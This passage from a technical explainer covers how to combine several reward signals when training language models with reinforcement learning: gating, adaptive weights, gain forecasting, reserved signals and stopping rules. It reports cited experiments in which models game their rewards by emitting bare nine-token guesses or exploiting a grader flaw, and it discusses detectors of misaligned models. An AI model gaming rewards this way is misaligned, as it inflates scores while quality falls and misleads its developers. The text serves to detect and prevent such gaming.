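where R_P is 1 for a correct answer and R_A is 1 for a brief one. The last column of the table shows the case λ = 1. The guess then earns 0.10 and the careful solution still earns 0.505.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with each of these rules. The secondary reward was for answers under 200 tokens in one test and for negative final answers in the other. Rewarding negative answers imitated a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives *pass@4*, the share of problems for which at least one of four answers was correct.

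| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Average length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Average of the two | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Constraint with a multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

The model learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens under every rule except gating. The proof doesn't cover the minimum, which gives no reward for a short wrong answer. But the minimum also gives no reward for a long correct answer, so a lucky short guess becomes the easiest way to get any reward. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked with negative answers but failed on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where pass@4 fell to 0.040. A developer who tuned the weights on one model could not have relied on them for the other.

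Gating lost about five percentage points compared with training on correctness alone and made the answers 44% shorter. The gate was an exact check in these tests and a set of unit tests in similar programming experiments. A reward model that scores flattery highly would be a much weaker gate, and Li and colleagues didn't test one.

They also propose a way to choose the primary signal without deciding in advance which one to trust. They train the model briefly on each signal alone and pick the one that moves the model least from its starting point, because learning a shortcut tends to require a large change. This method selected correctness in every setting they tested. As they acknowledge, though, a small change doesn't prove that a signal follows the true goal. A signal that gave every answer nearly the same score would also barely move the model.

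### Weights that change during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar collapse with rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and controlled length. When the rewards are weighted equally, a correct but badly formatted answer can score the same as a wrong one in the right format. Between steps 35 and 40 of one training run, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

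Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection keeps the weighted sum but updates the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average is below the others', if it varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 60.7% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training with this method, compared with 37.5% after training with fixed equal weights and 55.9% before training.

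The formatting score, however, was lower with adaptive weights than with fixed ones (70.2 against 94.4), and so was the average of all three criteria (66.8 against 75.4). The adaptive version is better if accuracy matters most, but it did worse when the three criteria were weighted equally. The gain in accuracy was also smaller on the other model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, which reached 18.6% with adaptive weights and 15.9% with fixed ones.

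These adaptive weights would be risky when several signals are meant to measure the same quality. A signal may vary a lot because it is noisy, and the method would give it more weight when it should get less. A signal that lags behind the others might be the only one the model hasn't learned to inflate, in which case more weight would help, or it might be unrelated to quality. The developer can't tell which from the training scores alone.

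### Which rule to start with

The right choice depends on the kind of error the developer expects and on whether the signals measure one quality or several goals.

| Situation | Rule to try first | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Several signals of one quality, with mostly separate errors and little optimisation | Weighted mean, or a plain mean if the signals are about equally good | Whether the signals can rank answers to the same prompt |
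| An accurate signal that is easy to inflate | Weighted mean with less weight on that signal | How far labelled quality rises when the model trains on that signal alone |
| Similar reward models that may each have a flaw of their own | Mean minus a disagreement penalty, or the minimum | Whether the scores share a scale, and whether good answers also cause disagreement |
| A signal that follows quality only up to a known level | Cap on that signal's contribution | Expert labels on outputs above and below the cap |
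| One goal that must come first, with a reliable check for it | Gate on that goal | How often the check passes wrong answers, and how many prompts have no passing answer |
| Several goals that the developer is willing to trade | Weighted sum with openly chosen weights | Whether the training method's rescaling changes the weights in practice |
| An error that all the signals share | None of these rules alone | Whether expert labels or a different kind of signal can expose the error |

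## Checking the estimate during training

Training can invalidate a measurement model fitted beforehand, so the developer has to keep checking it. Before training starts, the developer can forecast how much training on the score should improve quality, and decide which signals to keep out of training. During training, experts label fresh outputs and the developer tests whether the signals still behave as expected. The developer then uses the results to decide whether to continue, refit the measurement model or stop.

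### Forecasting the gain

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use several people's ratings of a set of outputs to forecast the effect of gentle optimisation. They call the method PACE, for Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion. Quality, J, is the average human rating, and r is the score the developer plans to optimise.

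PACE represents optimisation as a change in the weights of existing outputs. All outputs start with equal weight, and output i then gets a weight proportional to $e^{t r_i}$, so raising t moves weight toward high scores. No other reweighting achieves a higher average score at the same KL divergence from the starting weights. For m outputs with new weights $p_i$, that divergence is

$$d=\sum_i p_i\log(m\,p_i).$$

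It is zero when all the weights are equal. Giving the higher-scoring half of the outputs 72% of the weight, spread evenly, makes d about 0.10. (Gao and colleagues used d for the square root of the KL divergence, but here it is the divergence itself.)

For small d, the gain in average quality is approximately

$$\text{gain}\approx A\sqrt d+B\,d,$$

$$A=\sqrt2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r},\qquad B=E[\bar J Z^2]-\tfrac23\,E[\bar J Z]\,E[Z^3].$$

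Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the score, Z is the standardised score, and $\bar J$ is quality minus its average. A measures how strongly quality rises with the score at the start, and B measures how that benefit changes as weight moves toward high scores. B's first term is negative when outputs with extreme scores, high or low, are on average worse than the rest. This happens when quality rises steeply among low scores and levels off among high ones. The second term corrects for skewed scores, because the same shift takes more KL divergence when the upper tail is long.

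Suppose a third of the outputs score −1, a third 0 and a third 1, and the average qualities of these groups are 0, 1 and 1.2, respectively. Then A is 0.69 and B is −0.13.

| KL divergence d | Forecast from A alone | Forecast from A and B | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 0.04 | 0.139 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.10 | 0.219 | 0.206 | 0.203 |

The formula is accurate only near the starting point. At d = 1 it gives a gain of 0.56, but keeping only the top-scoring outputs would raise average quality by 0.47. A negative B therefore means the gains are starting to shrink, but it can't be used to predict when quality will fall.

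### How accurate the forecasts were

Choi and colleagues tested PACE on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. In these tests, one person's ratings served as the score and the other raters' average served as quality. A fourth test used GPT-4o's ratings of the summaries as the score. In each test, they estimated A and B from 30% of the items and forecast the gain on the other 70%, repeating this with 50 random splits. The table gives results at d = 0.10. The rating scales differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

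| Score being optimised | Actual gain | Average error, A alone | Average error, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of summaries (SummEval) | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4o's ratings of summaries | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Human ratings of translations (WMT MQM) | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Human ratings of stories (OpenMEVA-MAGS) | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Choi and colleagues also tried a forecast based only on the variances of the score and of quality, which would be right if the score's errors were unrelated to quality. It did worse than PACE in all four tests. For GPT-4o's ratings, its error was 0.151, more than twice the error from forecasting no gain. However, PACE was no more accurate than fitting a curve for quality that never falls as the score rises. PACE's advantage is that two numbers summarise the result.

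The main tests of PACE stop at d = 0.10, which is a serious limitation. When no scores tie, best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for two draws and 1.8 for 16. PACE therefore can't forecast the result of ordinary best-of-n, let alone the long training runs in which Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

These tests also pooled outputs from different prompts. A score that tracks how easy the prompt is could have a high A and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg found this problem with AI judges. A developer can avoid it by estimating A and B separately for each prompt and averaging each across prompts.

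Choi and colleagues checked the forecast against real training. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used one reward model to choose the preferred answers and a different one, kept out of training, to measure quality. For 200 new prompts with 32 existing answers each, they weighted every answer by how much more likely training had made it.

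Over three training runs, KL divergence averaged 0.040 and quality rose by 0.021. The ideal reweighting at the same divergence would have raised quality by 0.042. PACE forecast a rise of about 0.038, which is close to the ideal but nearly twice the actual rise. The check measured quality by a model's score and used no newly written answers, so the gap could differ in practice. Still, it would be prudent to treat a PACE forecast as the gain that efficient optimisation could achieve, and to expect less from training.

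A few extreme scores can also ruin the estimate of B. When Choi and colleagues made 1% of the story scores extreme outliers, the new estimates of B were almost unrelated to the original ones. They advise reporting the forecasts with and without B if its interval includes zero. Rating each of 300 outputs a second time takes 300 extra judgments. The developer can reuse them for any other score on the same outputs, but needs new estimates of A and B whenever the score or the judge's prompt changes.

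### Keeping signals out of training

A forecast describes what should happen. To find out what did happen, a developer needs signals that the model hasn't trained on.

The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why with a story about finding a French speaker. One person asks people to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French. The first passer-by asks ChatGPT for a translation and collects the money, so passing Bob's test doesn't show that someone speaks French. The post is about detecting models with goals their developers didn't intend, but the argument also applies to tests of quality.

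Bayes' rule makes the trade-off precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}.$$

Suppose half of all training runs produce a good model, and a test passes 90% of good models and 30% of bad ones. A model that passes then has a 75% chance of being good. If the developer trains on the test until every model passes, both pass rates become 100% and the chance falls back to 50%.

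Training on the test may also produce more good models, which is the argument for doing it. If it raised the share of good models from 50% to 80%, the developer would be better off, even though passing would no longer be evidence that a model is good, but if the share rose only to 65%, keeping the test in reserve would have been better. A weak test is also of little use in reserve. If only 1% of models are good and they are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, about 2% of the models that pass are good. And a developer who can afford only one training run can't discard a model that fails.

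There is no general rule against training on a good signal. But to tell whether training raised the share of good models to 80% or left it at 50%, the developer needs a signal that wasn't used in training. Developers should therefore keep at least one signal out of training, however useful it would be as a reward.

That signal also shouldn't be used to choose checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each has a measured quality with a standard error of two points. The highest measurement will be about 3.7 points too high on average, just by chance. If a developer repeatedly adjusts the training until a reserved test improves, the effect is similar. One solution is to choose checkpoints with one signal and assess the final choice with another that nobody has consulted before.

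A reserved signal should also have different errors from the training signals, which OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 did not. Splitting one panel's expert labels into a training half and a reserved half separates the random errors, but any bias the experts share, such as trusting answers with references, will be in both halves. A different group of experts, or a program that checks the facts, would be a better reserved signal.

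### Labelling fresh outputs

Once training begins, the developer should regularly have experts label a random sample of the current model's outputs. Afrin and Shihab point out that good results on a fixed benchmark are no substitute for this, because the trained model writes different answers. The sample should include outputs on which the signals agree, since they may all share the same error. Mixing in some previously labeled outputs, without telling the experts which ones they are, also helps, because a change in their labels would show that the experts' standards have changed.

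The most useful quantity to track is *inflation*, the rise in estimated quality minus the rise in labelled quality. Measuring inflation takes fewer labels than measuring quality itself, because subtracting each output's label from its estimate removes most of the real variation in quality between outputs.

In the earlier example with a human rating, a reward model and usage, the estimate had an error variance of about 0.25. Suppose the expert labels have independent errors, also with a variance of 0.25. The difference between estimate and label then has a variance of 0.50, while the labels alone have a variance of 1.25. With 200 labelled outputs from before training and 200 from after, the standard error is 0.07 for inflation and 0.11 for the change in labelled quality. This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting inflation of 0.2 at the 5% significance level.

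The estimate has to pull high scores toward the average, because selection alone would inflate a raw average of the signals.

### Testing for drift in the scores

Expert labels are expensive, but the signals can score thousands of new outputs. A developer can use these scores to look for *drift*, meaning a change in how the signals relate to quality or to each other. Comparing the signals' correlations before and after training is misleading because, as in the earlier selection calculation, correlations can fall even when no loading has changed.

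The right comparison is with the correlations that selection alone would produce:

1. Divide the new outputs into bands by aggregate score, and note the share in each band.
2. Reweight the reference outputs so that each band has the same share.
3. Calculate the correlations between signals in the reweighted reference outputs.
4. Compare them with the correlations in the new outputs.

If the developer will use the score to choose between answers to the same prompt, it makes sense to first subtract each signal's average for that prompt. For best-of-n, the developer can apply the same selection to batches of reference outputs.

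Reweighting reduces the effective number of reference outputs. Choi and colleagues calculate that after best-of-n selection, the effective share is (2n − 1)/n², which is 75% for two draws, 44% for four and 23% for eight. If the new outputs fall in bands with almost no reference outputs, the comparison is impossible and the developer needs new labels.

To see how many outputs the test takes, suppose two signals had a correlation of 0.6 before training and selection alone would reduce it to 0.5. The developer wants an 80% chance of noticing if it has actually fallen to 0.3. Correlations are easier to compare after the transformation

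$$z(r)=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which gives each one a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ when the scores are roughly normal. Here z(0.5) is 0.549 and z(0.3) is 0.310. A two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power requires a difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

$$n=3+\frac{2\times2.80^2}{(0.549-0.310)^2}\approx276$$

outputs in each sample, using unrounded values. If the selection pressure was like best-of-4, the developer would need about 630 reference outputs to have an effective 276. Detecting a smaller fall, from 0.5 to 0.4, takes nearly 1,000 per sample. Testing three pairs of signals at each of ten checkpoints means 30 tests, and a threshold strict enough to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% roughly doubles the 276.

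The pattern of changes can help locate the problem.

| Pattern in the new outputs | Likely explanations | What expert labels would add |
|---|---|---|
| One signal correlates less with all the others than selection predicts | Training has inflated that signal, or it follows quality less closely | Which of the two has happened |
| Two signals correlate more with each other than predicted, but not with the rest | A flaw that both share | Whether outputs that both rate highly are worse than they look |
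| The training signals rise but a reserved signal doesn't | A flaw shared by the training signals, or a reserved signal that misses a real improvement | Whether quality has risen |
| All the signals rise and their correlations match the prediction | A real improvement, or a flaw that raises every score | The only way to tell them apart, unless a reserved signal lacks the flaw |

The middle two patterns suggest a shared flaw. The last is the most dangerous because it looks like success, as uniform flattery did in the earlier example. Counting simple features sometimes gives a hint, such as the growing share of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues saw. But developers can only count features they have thought of, so they need routine expert labelling even when every test on the scores looks fine.

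### Refitting or stopping

Here is an invented training run with 200 expert labels from before training and 200 at each checkpoint. Gains are relative to the starting model.

| Checkpoint | Estimated gain | Gain according to experts | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Inflation gives an earlier warning than labelled quality. At checkpoint 3, inflation is more than four standard errors above zero, while labelled quality is still rising. Labelled quality falls at checkpoint 4, but the fall is smaller than its standard error, so a developer who waited for clear evidence of a fall would train for too long. Stopping at checkpoint 3 would be reasonable, because the score rose by 0.20 after checkpoint 2 while the experts found a gain of only 0.02. With 200 labels, they could have missed a somewhat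 larger gain, so a developer reluctant to stop could pause and buy more labels.

The next step depends on the cause. If one signal is responsible, the developer can reduce its weight by refitting the model on labelled outputs from before and during training. Refitting on only the latest outputs can make the weights swing back and forth, as in the examples of manipulable signals. If all the signals share the flaw, refitting can't remove it, and the developer needs a signal that measures the flaw or doesn't have it. In both cases, training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the inflation began, because later checkpoints have already learned to exploit the old score.

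The developer should write down the stopping rule before training starts, including the smallest gain that would justify continuing. Otherwise the developer can easily set aside an unwelcome result, as OpenAI did with its expert testers' doubts before the April 2025 update. The rule also has to account for repeated checks, because ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A developer might accept that rate if an alarm only triggers more labelling, and use a stricter threshold for abandoning the run.

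### What a guarantee would require

Statistical tests can miss a problem, so a guaranteed limit on how much optimisation can reduce quality would be better. Afrin and Shihab derive such a limit, which they call a certificate, for selecting the best of a fixed number of outputs.

The certificate applies their two-anchor correction to pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each anchor, one subtracts its score from the aggregate score and takes the difference between the two answers, which cancels any offset that belongs to the prompt. Half the average product of the two anchors' differences estimates the variance of the aggregate score's error. To turn the estimate into an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ, one adds

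$$C_1C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where m is the number of pairs and C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible differences for the two anchors. With all scores between 0 and 1, both are 2.

This added term made the limit uninformative in Afrin and Shihab's earlier test with 80 pairs. They tried 855 combinations of judges, rules and numbers of draws, and in every one the certified limit on the loss was the largest loss possible on the scale. The term shrinks only with the square root of m, so a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. That many are needed because the certificate assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors beyond its range.

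Even with that many pairs, the certificate would not cover training, because it applies only to outputs drawn from the same source as the certified pairs. The extension to searches that react to earlier scores doesn't cover training either, because training can violate the extension's conditions on the errors. A developer could certify each checkpoint with another 100,000 pairs, but each certificate would cover only selection among that checkpoint's outputs.
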